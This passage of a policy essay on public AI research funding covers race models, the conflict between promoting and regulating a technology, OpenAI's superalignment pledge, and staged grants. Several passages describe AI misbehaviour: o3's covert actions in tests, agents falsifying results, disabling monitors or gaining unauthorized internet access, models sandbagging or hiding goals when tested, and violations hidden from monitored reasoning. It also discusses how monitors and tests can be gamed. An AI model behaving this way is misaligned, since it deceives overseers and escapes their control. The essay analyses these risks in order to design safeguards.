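In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, and adding firms shifts resources toward speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect advanced AI to do them more harm than good. Each firm reasons that a disaster caused by a rival would harm it even if it stopped racing, so it might as well try to win.

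Giving every firm more resources can raise or lower the risk, depending on the same critical number. With few firms, extra resources may improve safety because firms can invest in both safety and speed, according to the university's summary (UChicago Harris, 2026). In Jensen and colleagues' model, the effect depends instead on how much harder safety gets as performance rises. If a ministry faces only a few leading companies, the first model could therefore predict that a chip program would lower the risk, while Jensen and colleagues' model could predict that the same program would raise it.

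The models also differ on what rivals do when one company becomes more careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company credibly commits to slowing down, its competitors should too. They think a cautious public AI project could have a similar effect. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of the three labs cuts capability research almost to zero, the others reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. It would fall to 6% if all three labs followed the same rule. Rivals could even speed up in response to a small slowdown if the prize for winning is small compared with the rest of their business.

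Jensen and colleagues' result about careful developers is compatible with the finding that caution spreads, because the two concern different cases. A subsidy makes a developer a stronger competitor, while a promise to slow down makes it a weaker one. A public program would therefore do better to pay a careful company for slower and safer development than to give it computing power that it can also use to race.

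Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competition can lead companies to deploy too early, to gain an advantage, or too late, because they want to learn from a rival's experience. If a company has been waiting to learn from a rival, deploying earlier isn't necessarily reckless.

### Shared methods can make caution cheaper for everyone

Unlike a subsidy to one company, a published safety method is available to every developer, so none has to fall behind to be careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes developers that accept safety measures as long as the total loss of usefulness stays within a limit. Suppose a developer will give up at most 5% of its model's usefulness, and monitoring would reduce usefulness by 4% and containment by 3%. The developer could adopt only one of them. If public research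 halved both losses, it could adopt both and give up 3.5%.

Companies could also develop such methods together, as *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) recommends. The public program would then add less to what companies do on their own, but every developer would still get the methods.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the best theoretical support for sharing. In its model, two companies can change speed or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate $g$, a fraction of the companies' top speed, and both companies benefit from it. A disaster can end both companies' profits, but only once the leading AI exceeds what safety knowledge can handle.

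In the simplest case, the yearly risk $\lambda$ is the same however far the companies go beyond that point. If racing at top speed would make both companies' profits grow at a rate $m$, they do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing forever when

$$\lambda \ge (1-g)\,m.$$

If $m$ is 5% a year and safety advances at 20% of top speed, companies do better by keeping pace with safety only when racing carries a risk of at least 4% a year. If safety advances at 80% of top speed, that threshold drops to 1%, because companies give up much less by waiting.

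Each company may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain and racing harder, but racing can persist when risk is low, even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their strongest models for a while, since one could build a lead before the other notices.

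Gan's result is less hopeful largely because the companies in that model choose one speed at the start and keep it, while those in Fudenberg and Koh's model watch each other and respond. Real companies fall in between, because they can see what their rivals release but not everything their rivals have built. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that some level of capability is completely safe, which may make waiting more attractive in their model than it is in reality.

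### Which assumptions have researchers measured?

The best measured part of these models is how performance improves with computing. Jensen and colleagues cite many experiments on this, and a few in which scores on safety benchmarks also improved with scale. They cite no measurement of $\theta$, although their main result depends on it. A researcher could begin to estimate $\theta$ by measuring how much more work it takes to make a stronger model as resistant to misuse as a weaker one.

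How companies respond also depends heavily on the value of a head start. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is enough to win. Gan's model assumes that a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. Gan chose this figure so that the labs in the model would spend half of their computing on capability research, rather than estimating it from market data.

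In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants were much more likely to make an unsafe choice if their rival had just made one. They made somewhat fewer unsafe choices when their own risk was higher, but chance could explain that difference. The lack of a clear response to risk is weak evidence against strong risk compensation, which requires people to respond to changes in risk. The response to rivals suggests that a safety method will do more good if companies can see their rivals using it. But executives with billions of dollars at stake may not behave like people in a simple game.

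Nobody appears to have measured displacement in AI safety, where companies cut their own safety work in response to public funding, even though it would be one of the easier things to study. A ministry could choose ten safety areas, fund five at random in the first year, and fund the other five two years later. It could also ask companies to report each year how many researchers and how much computing they devote to each area. A larger fall in these resources in the areas funded first would be a direct sign of displacement.

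## What happens when one organization must both promote a technology and make it safe?

Like companies, a mixed program can offset a safety grant if staff and money meant for safety drift toward its other mission. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why this happens with a model of an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. One of their examples is paying teachers based on their students' test scores. Critics expect this to make teachers drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

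Suppose a research director at the ministry spends $t_c$ hours a week on chips and $t_s$ hours on safety, and the public benefit is

$$\sqrt{t_c\,t_s},$$

so that neither kind of work is worth anything without the other. The director will happily work 40 hours for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how they are divided. The ministry asks for 20 hours of each, and the benefit is 20. Then the ministry adds a bonus for faster chips but none for safety, because nobody can agree on how to measure it. Moving an hour from safety to chips now costs the director nothing and raises the bonus. The director moves all 20 hours and works five more, and the benefit falls to $\sqrt{45 \times 0} = 0$.

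In a case like this, Holmstrom and Milgrom find that the best bonus is zero, however accurately the ministry can measure the chips. Real directors usually care about both tasks, so the shift would be less extreme. If an extra hour on chips is worth $B_c$, an extra hour on safety is worth $B_s$, and each extra chip hour takes $d$ hours from safety, the best bonus is proportional to

$$B_c - d\,B_s.$$

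If safety hours are worth twice as much as chip hours and each chip hour displaces half an hour of safety work, the best bonus is again zero. If chip work made the director's safety work easier, $d$ would be negative and the bonus should be larger.

The employer can also divide the work between two people. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that one person should then get the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, with strong rewards only for the second person. ARIA already does something like this, since different directors run its hardware and safety programs. But the split only prevents directors from taking time away from safety to work on hardware. If ministers judge the whole agency by its chips, its leaders still have a reason to move money from the safety program to the hardware program.

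### The Atomic Energy Commission

Congress created the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946. In 1954, Congress told the AEC to both encourage a commercial nuclear industry and protect the public from its hazards, in addition to the agency's weapons work. Walker and Wellock conclude in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (2010) that the AEC took safety seriously but saw industrial growth as the more immediate need.

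An early example is the fast breeder, a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build one within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's expert advisers reported that they had too little information to say it would be safe there. In June the AEC's chairman told Congress that he planned to attend the groundbreaking, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to allow construction. In August the commissioners voted three to one to allow it, on the condition that the utilities resolve the safety questions before running the reactor. Commissioner Harold Vance said that they would not ordinarily do this, but that waiting "might delay a very important program". In 1966, after the reactor had started up, a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant and some of the fuel melted, though no dangerous amount of radiation escaped.

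The AEC's handling of its own safety research is a closer parallel to a mixed AI program. By the late 1960s utilities were ordering much larger reactors, and experts had realized that a melting core might break through the containment building. Safety then depended heavily on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tested at that scale. In 1963 the AEC had begun a \$19.4 million project to find out what happens when a reactor loses its coolant. It planned to build a small reactor called LOFT in the Idaho desert and deliberately cut off its coolant in the winter of 1968.

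The Atomic Energy Commission diverted money from the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT) and other research on the safety of existing reactors to the development of fast breeder reactors. The staff who reviewed new plants needed the results of that research but had no research budget of their own, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Shaw Effect* (2024). Construction of LOFT stopped from May 1968 to October 1970.

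Researchers in Idaho meanwhile ran smaller tests on an electrically heated model of a reactor core. In early 1971 they found that about 90% of the emergency cooling water flowed out through the break in the pipe without reaching the core. The model was 9 inches long and a real core was 12 feet, so the tests did not show that real systems would fail. But they showed that the AEC's methods for predicting such accidents were unreliable. The AEC, which was then seeking political support for the breeder reactor, tried to keep the results from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it.

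LOFT would probably have been late anyway. Reactor makers changed the metal around their fuel, which forced a redesign. Milton Shaw, the AEC's head of reactor development, halted the work when it was about 10% complete because he feared that unreliable parts would ruin the results. His new standards were so strict that suppliers refused to bid on one of the pumps. Shaw also held the defensible view that studying a meltdown in detail was wasteful when good engineering could prevent it. The AEC did sometimes grant requests for safety money. In a meeting record published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a safety official describes needing \$100,000 redirected to safety research. The development division was slow to respond, but the money came once the need was undeniable.

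So the AEC's two duties explain only part of LOFT's delay. They explain more of the secrecy, because an agency without a breeder reactor program to defend would have had less reason to hide the tests.

Congress split the AEC in 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over safety, and a new energy research agency took over development. Both began work on January 19, 1975 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The law also gave the NRC its own research office, led by a director whom the commission appoints (*42 USC 5845*). LOFT ran its first nuclear test in December 1978, about ten years late.

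Separation did not immediately produce a regulator that put safety first. In March 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing plants that it had not given primary consideration to overall safety. One NRC commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". This is not very surprising, since the NRC inherited the AEC's regulatory staff and Congress had acted during an energy crisis. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) describes ending the conflict of duties as an additional purpose of a bill meant to make the country self-sufficient in energy.

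The pressure to promote nuclear power also persisted. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, traces five decades of attempts to reform the NRC. One of the latest is the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which directed the NRC to regulate without unnecessarily limiting the benefits of nuclear energy.

### The Federal Aviation Administration

A 1958 law required the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) both to promote civil aviation and to make flying safe. Critics blamed this dual role after ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida in May 1996, killing all 110 people on board. The plane was carrying old oxygen generators, which started or fed a fire in a cargo hold designed to smother fires by limiting the supply of air. That design doesn't work if the cargo produces its own oxygen.

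After a cargo fire in 1988, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate airlines, had urged the FAA to require smoke detectors and fire extinguishers in such holds. The FAA declined because it judged the benefits would not justify the cost. After the crash, the board named the FAA's decision as one of the probable causes, along with the contractor's poor packing of the generators and ValuJet's poor supervision of the contractor. An FAA memo written three months before the crash had suggested making ValuJet requalify for its operating certificate.

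It's hard to say how much the duty to promote aviation mattered here. A regulator with no such duty would also have compared costs and benefits and might have reached the same wrong answer. The memo could equally reflect slow management.

In October 1996, Congress replaced the FAA's duty to promote aviation with a weaker duty to encourage it, and made safety the agency's highest priority. But the legislators who negotiated the final text wrote that they did not intend to change the FAA's organization or functions, and mainly wanted to address public perceptions. The FAA did require fire detectors and extinguishers in airliner cargo holds in 1998, though the ValuJet crash of May 1996 was reason enough to do so.

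The later certification of the Boeing 737 MAX was better evidence of how little the new wording had changed. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The FAA had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. A House committee reported in 2020 that FAA managers had several times overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The FAA no longer had a legal duty to promote aviation, but it still relied on Boeing's engineers and was under pressure not to delay the company's products.

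### The Minerals Management Service

The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the US Interior Department, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies and collected the government's share of the proceeds. It also enforced safety rules for offshore drilling. In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers. About 4.9 million barrels of oil then leaked into the Gulf of Mexico (The Regulatory Review, *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, 2011). A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would break up the MMS because its missions conflicted.

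The billions of dollars a year that leases brought in were easy to count, while a well that didn't blow out attracted no attention. The national commission on the spill reported in 2011 that revenue had depended more and more on drilling in deep water, where the risks were greater, and that oversight had not kept up. But it found too that the industry had resisted stronger oversight, and that neither Congress nor several presidents had mustered the support to impose it. In the best-known scandal at the MMS, the department's inspector general found in 2008 that employees had accepted gifts from oil companies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because those employees sold oil and gas and did not inspect rigs.

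The Interior Department moved revenue collection to a separate office in October 2010. A year later it divided the rest into one bureau for leasing and another for safety. It also tightened the rules on well design and required companies to have safety management programs, so any later improvement could have come from the rules instead of the new structure. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2016 that the reorganization had not fixed long-standing weaknesses in investigations, environmental compliance and enforcement.

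### Are competing duties the real cause?

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) uses a statistical analysis and a case study of offshore oil regulation to challenge the common view that regulators fail because they have other missions. The organization of the Minerals Management Service partly supports his doubts. Its revenue division had its own associate director and worked mainly from Colorado, while most of the offshore staff dealt with the Gulf. An engineer who reviewed a well plan in the Gulf had little to do with royalties. However, leasing and safety were in the same division, so a conflict between opening new areas and supervising them carefully is more plausible.

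Political pressure is the main rival explanation for the MMS's failure. *Why Agencies Fail* argues that the MMS was not primarily to blame for the spill, because it sped up permits as members of Congress from the Gulf region expected. A regulator with only one duty would have answered to the same members. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Regulatory Blowout* (2010) calls the spill entirely preventable and says that the MMS deserved much of the criticism it received. The two views are partly compatible, since an agency can fail badly at its job because the politicians who control it want something else.

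Hindsight also makes an agency's structure look more important than it is. After a disaster, investigators often find that the agency had competing missions, but they rarely study agencies that had competing missions and no disaster. If half of all agencies have competing missions, then half of the failures should happen at those agencies even if the missions have no effect.

Present evidence suggests that giving one organization both duties probably does some harm, mostly by making it easier to postpone safety work when money or time is short. Assigning the duties to separate organizations removes one source of pressure to postpone that work, but the NRC's early years and the 737 MAX suggest that it does little about pressure from Congress or industry.

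### What does separation cost?

Safety staff can learn a lot from being close to the technology. Carrigan describes the argument that supervising banks gives the US Federal Reserve better information for setting interest rates and deciding which banks to rescue in a crisis. Opponents reply that several large banks failed under the Fed's supervision, so the information evidently did not make it a good supervisor.

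American aviation is a more encouraging example. In the late 1990s the FAA and the airlines set up a joint team to study accident data and agree on remedies. The FAA says the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% over the following decade. New equipment and other changes must have contributed, but the team could not have done its work without data and cooperation from the companies the FAA regulated.

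Expertise can also be too scarce to divide between two agencies. After the dispute over the breeder reactor near Detroit, congressional staff considered splitting the AEC and advised against it, mainly because it would be hard to recruit qualified people for a purely regulatory agency. AI safety has a similar shortage. Researchers who can study frontier models often want to work where those models are, so a separate safety agency without that access may end up with weaker staff and older models.

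A ministry can keep researchers together but decide their funding separately. The AEC's safety reviewers would have been better off with a small budget of their own, even if they worked in the same building as the breeder program.

### How much of this applies to a research funder?

All three agencies regulated an industry and could stop a company from building a reactor, flying a plane or drilling a well. Companies therefore had a strong reason to influence them, and a lenient decision could lead directly to deaths. A ministry that only awards grants issues no permits, so the FAA and MMS cases and the 1956 breeder permit are weak evidence of how it would choose projects.

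LOFT is more relevant, because the AEC was acting there as a research funder. It had promised safety research and then spent some of the money on a technology it was eager to build. A mixed AI program could easily do the same. Suppose the ministry in the worked example takes \$100 million from its \$200 million of safety grants and spends it on chips. By the earlier measure, the world would lose 2.4 months of safety research and gain about two hours of capability research. The money would make little difference to the chip program, but the safety program would lose half of its effect.

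Like the AEC, the ministry also has an incentive for secrecy. If research funded by a safety grant shows that the ministry's new chips make dangerous models easier to train, the officials who run the chip program have a reason to delay publication. The risk is smaller when independent university researchers hold the grants and can publish without the ministry's approval.

The regulators' experience applies fully to a central public project that builds advanced AI and decides when to release it. Like the AEC, the project would be judging the safety of something it had promised to deliver. Giving a separate body authority over release could help, as could setting aside funds for safety, but a ministry that never releases a model would not need the separate body.

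### OpenAI's 20% pledge

The closest AI example is a private company, OpenAI. In July 2023 it announced a superalignment team to research how to ensure that AI systems much smarter than people follow human intentions. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team, which aimed to solve the core technical problems in that time.

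OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing it had in July 2023, which was a fixed amount at a company that was growing very fast. If OpenAI had 100 units then, the pledge was worth 20, which would be only 2% of its total if that grew to 1,000 units by the fourth year. The pledge also didn't specify a schedule, so the team might have received 20 units every year, 5 units a year, or almost nothing until the end.

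Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it never came close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. They also described confusion about how to calculate the share. Leike and Sutskever both left OpenAI that month. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it and moved its remaining members to other research groups.

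Holmstrom and Milgrom's model fits this account well. A company can see within weeks whether a product brings in customers, but it has no accepted measure of progress toward controlling superhuman AI. When the same chips could serve either purpose, the company had a stronger reason to use them for the product.

There are other explanations, though. Chips were scarce in 2023, and ChatGPT had grown faster than OpenAI expected. In November 2023, Sutskever voted with the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman returned within days, and the superalignment team lost much of its influence with the company's leaders. Most of the evidence comes from people who had left or who spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not publish accounts of the team's computing that would show which explanation is right. The team did produce useful research, including a study of whether a weak model can supervise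 a stronger one, and helped to launch \$10 million in grants for outside researchers.

Since then, OpenAI has emphasized oversight more than reserving a share of its computing for safety. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee independent of Altman, with the power to delay a model's release, and it kept the committee under its nonprofit parent when it restructured in October 2025. Its separate safety teams have not lasted as long. A team that advised on readiness for very advanced AI closed in October 2024, and a mission alignment team set up in September 2024 lasted until February 2026.

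OpenAI's safety research continued without the superalignment team. In December 2024, OpenAI described a way of training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. In September 2025, working with the evaluation group Apollo Research, it reported that a related method had cut the rate at which its o3 model took covert actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%, though some of that drop may have come from the model recognizing that it was being tested. The loss of the superalignment team is hard to judge from these results alone, because OpenAI had commercial reasons to make its current models behave well, while the team's original subject, AI much smarter than its supervisors, offered no such immediate return.

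## Which funding rules could tie capability money to safety results?

OpenAI promised its superalignment team a share of its computing power, but when the team received less than promised, the company's other projects continued as before. A government that pays for capability research can set stricter terms. It could fund only capabilities that help safety, reserve part of the budget for safety, pay in stages that depend on test results, or let a separate body decide what the grantee may release.

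### Choosing capabilities that help safety

A mixed program could favor capability grants for AI that helps people deal with the risks, as Forethought proposes for an international AI project. Forethought's examples include AI that makes forecasts, analyzes policy options, finds agreements that benefit both sides, or quickly teaches officials about a new technology. Forethought hopes that superhuman systems in such narrow fields, like those that already exist for chess, will arrive before more general and dangerous ones.

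DARPA did something similar for cyberdefense with its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems that find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The systems found 54 of the flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43 of them, and they also found 18 real flaws. The prize rewarded defense most, because a working repair earned more points than a discovery.

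But attackers look for flaws too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company's Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, all without human direction. A grant that makes a model better at finding flaws could easily make it better at exploiting them. DARPA's finalists also had to publish their systems, so attackers can run them on software that nobody has repaired yet. A ministry could avoid much of this problem by paying to repair flaws that existing models find in widely used software. This would improve defense without funding the training of a stronger model.

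Automated safety research is a harder case because an AI that can design and run alignment experiments could probably do the same for capabilities. Forethought considers the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability, because AI that fully automates this research could make further progress extremely fast.

Suppose a dangerous model is 36 months away and dependable safeguards are 48 months away. The safeguards need 24 months of research, then 24 months of testing and regulation that AI can't speed up. A tool that doubles the speed of all AI research brings the model forward to month 18 and the safeguards to month 36. The time without safeguards grows from 12 months to 18, even though the tool sped up both kinds of research equally. If only safety researchers had the tool, the safeguards would be ready in month 36, when the model arrives.

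Who may use such a tool therefore matters more than what its developers intend it for. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes that a board in a centralized government project set limits on what AI researchers may do, with closer oversight as they speed up the work. A ministry that only makes grants can more simply pay for safety researchers to use existing models, which gives capability teams nothing new.

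Cheaper computing does worst on this test, because it cuts the cost of training the next model as well as monitoring the current one. A ministry that wants to fund hardware could choose a narrower project. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests developing chips with built-in controls that would let countries check whether others are obeying a treaty on AI. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) gives secure environments for large training runs as another example. Since this work has clear milestones, the government could promise to buy the product before anyone has built it.

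Any such sorting will sometimes go wrong. Forethought warns that other developers might turn a permitted model into a dangerous one with further training, and a reader of its proposal doubted that anyone could clearly define automated AI research. The ministry should therefore test each grantee's work before it is published, since the application describes only what the team hoped to build.

### Reserving a share

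A set-aside is simpler, because the ministry has to recognize safety research but not judge every capability. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio et al., 2024) calls on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. In 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed minimum shares of computing for safety. Safety teams often lack computing, and a share of current computing grows with the company, unlike OpenAI's 20% pledge. However, a computing share doesn't pay for researchers, and a company could count ordinary product training toward it.

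RAND, an American research organization, examined whether a national program with a fixed budget of \$10 billion could pay for itself under different assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs, according to the abstract reproduced in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026). As a simple illustration, if a disaster would cost \$1 trillion, a \$10 billion program breaks even when it lowers the chance of that disaster by one percentage point. If the disaster would cost \$10 trillion, a tenth of a point is enough.

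This is a different kind of break-even from the one in the worked example. It can justify spending \$10 billion on safety, but it doesn't determine how much the same government may also spend on capabilities.

Kraprayoon thinks American agencies could move a smaller share, 5% to 10%, of their existing AI research money to security and assurance. CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb* puts federal spending on non-defense AI research at roughly \$3.3 billion in fiscal year 2025. The table applies the proposals to that budget and assumes the \$10 billion program would last ten years.

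| Proposal | Safety money per year |
|---|---|
| 5% of the budget | \$165 million |
| 10% of the budget | \$330 million |
| \$10 billion over ten years | \$1 billion |
| One third of the budget | \$1.1 billion |

Even the smallest of these sums is 11 times CAISI's budget. Researchers could probably use that much, and perhaps much more. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 experts where an extra \$10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. All but one identified at least one area that was both important and tractable with that funding. The survey divided the field into 105 areas, so giving each area \$10 million over two years would cost \$525 million a year, about half of the one-third share.

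Experts also rated eight areas as highly important but too difficult for \$10 million, including protecting model weights and understanding more deeply how models reason. Larger programs in those areas could use some of the remaining money. The rankings are rough, though, because only three to nine experts rated each of the top five areas.

For companies, one third of the \$400 billion in the worked example would be \$133 billion, more than 250 times the world's safety spending. The field has too few people to spend that much well. A share that rises as more researchers join would waste less money, but it would give up some of the benefit of early safety work.

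#### What the genome set-aside bought

The Human Genome Project's 5% set-aside paid for research on subjects such as privacy, discrimination and the fair use of genetic tests. In 2008 Congress passed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act, which bars health insurers and employers from using genetic information against people. Patient groups and leaders of the genome project also campaigned for the law, so the research was only part of the reason it passed.

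The law also came late, five years after the project finished in 2003, and it does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance. A 1996 law had already given some protection to people in group health plans.

Researchers who received the reserved money had no power over the sequencing work, and officials had no duty to act on their findings. In 1992 a House committee called for an independent body to review the policy questions the project raised. A ministry could likewise fund excellent studies showing that its AI agents evade monitoring, yet keep paying for stronger agents on schedule.

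A better set-aside would give the researchers it funds some influence over the rest of the budget. If they report a serious hazard in a capability project, the rules could require the ministry to publish a response before making the next payment. This would also make it harder to meet the set-aside by relabeling capability research as safety research, because relabeled projects would produce few such reports.

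### Releasing money in stages

The US government has withheld research money over safety before. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous germs at federal laboratories, it paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. It also asked researchers who already had funding for such experiments to stop voluntarily, and it later exempted several projects.

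In December 2017 the government ended the pause and began reviewing proposals for the riskiest experiments before funding them. Officials had to judge whether someone could reasonably anticipate that an experiment would create a more dangerous germ. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the policy did not define that standard. A stage gate for AI would have the same weakness if it applied only to grants that applicants expected to produce dangerous capabilities.

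One grant from this period shows how even a precise condition can fail when it depends on the grantee to notice and report a problem. In 2016 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) decided that EcoHealth Alliance's planned experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan fell outside the pause, but it required the researchers to stop and notify the agency if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said that EcoHealth had not promptly reported a result in which an altered virus made mice sicker. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018. The NIH also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the COVID-19 virus to have become it.

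AI companies have also recently adopted stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes separate protections for research, staff use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, the strongest models have no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI.

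The stage for staff use has already proved valuable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. Limited use by staff revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to develop new tests. Without this stage, customers might have found those failures first.

These reviews can still be too lenient, since OpenAI sets the tests, runs them and judges the results. Outsiders might not do much better with current methods. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

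### A sample three-stage grant

Suppose a ministry offers \$50 million over three years to a team that wants to build an AI agent for materials research. The agent will plan experiments, run simulations and write up the results. Under the grant's terms, it commits a serious violation if it falsifies results, disables the monitor or gains unauthorized internet access.

| Stage | Payment | Test | If the team fails |
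|---|---|---|---|
| Research in a closed environment, 12 months | \$10 million | Outside evaluators provoke 200 attempted violations, and the team's monitor must catch at least 190 | Capability work stops. The team may spend \$1 million of the next payment on repairs and take one new test. A second failure ends the grant. |
| Use by the team's own staff, 12 months | \$15 million | Evaluators inspect 1,000 tasks and find no serious violations | Staff use stops. The team must explain the cause and repeat the stage at its own expense. |
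| Public release, 12 months | \$20 million at release and \$5 million a year later | A separate body accepts the safety case, and serious incidents then stay below an agreed limit | Without an accepted safety case, there is no release and no payment. If incidents exceed the limit, the team withdraws the agent and loses the last \$5 million. |

This grant puts most of the money behind a safety test, but a team could pass all three without building a safe agent.

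A team might pass the first test by luck. A monitor that catches 93% of attempted violations has a 17% chance of catching at least 190 out of 200. One retest raises its chance of passing to 30%, and five attempts would raise it to 60%. The team could also train its monitor on the kinds of violation that evaluators usually provoke. Or the agent may recognize the test and, as Hastings-Woodhouse warns, hide its goals or deliberately perform badly.

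The second test sounds strict because it allows no serious violations. But if a fraction $p$ of tasks involves a violation, the chance of finding none in 1,000 independent tasks is

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

That chance is still about 5% when $p$ is 0.3%, so a clean result is compatible with a rate of up to 3 violations per 1,000 tasks at the usual 95% confidence level. If customers gave the released agent a million tasks, it could commit up to 3,000 serious violations. The team could also improve the record by giving the agent only easy tasks that year. And if the team penalizes the agent for mentioning violations in its reasoning, evaluators may find fewer in the logs even as the behavior gets worse, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning suggests.

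The third test depends on how the team writes its safety case and counts incidents, and honest people can disagree about a number close to a limit. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, though not yet by a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic admitted in the private version of its risk report that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The evaluation group METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

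A grant can deal with such cases by applying its limits to the highest plausible estimate. An estimate of 1.97 with any reasonable margin of error would then count as crossing a limit of 2. Evaluators should also write fresh test cases, choose which staff tasks to inspect and publish the number of attempts. The ministry should pay evaluators the same fee whatever they find. It could also let a team that reports its own failure keep its place in the program, so that teams lose less by reporting failures than by hiding them.

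Even with a well-designed test, a team that fails after the first stage has already spent \$10 million of public money on a prototype, which a company may then finish privately. The ministry could keep the right to restrict the release of anything it paid for, as ARIA intended with the strict conditions on its cancelled award. That right would cover code and model weights, but not what the researchers had learned.

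### Giving the release decision to a separate body

The third stage gives a separate body the power to refuse release, because the ministry that chose the project may be reluctant to stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse describes such a body for a centralized American project to build AI that matches people in all cognitive tasks. Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to stop training runs and block the use of finished models.

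Researchers would need the board's approval before and after the first stage of training, before staff use the model, and whenever it gets access to new systems or data. Each time, they would present a safety case, which the board could approve only by a supermajority. A team separate from the people managing the risk would estimate the chance of catastrophe. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

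Nuclear oversight provides several models. In 1945 a panel of four physicists helped the Interim Committee advise the president on nuclear matters, but they weren't full members and their advice wasn't binding. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees weapons sites, is stronger. Its members must be respected experts, no more than three of the five may belong to one party, and the Energy Department must respond to its recommendations but need not accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can set binding rules. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the AI board to have binding power too, but limited as far as possible to technical safety.

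That limit could be hard to keep, as Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges, because fear of a rival can affect how much risk the board considers acceptable. Qualified members would also be scarce, and people who know machine learning well don't necessarily understand catastrophic risk. The proposal recommends candidates from CAISI and from independent groups such as METR, but those groups are already busy assessing companies. IFP estimated that CAISI needs \$84 million a year for its existing tasks, so a release board would need separate funding.

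OpenAI already has a weaker version of this structure. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects them, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's nonprofit commitments, committee chair Zico Kolter testified in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested that a model be delayed. This is encouraging evidence that a safety body can delay a commercial product, though it doesn't show how long the delays lasted.

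### What outside assessors can see and publish

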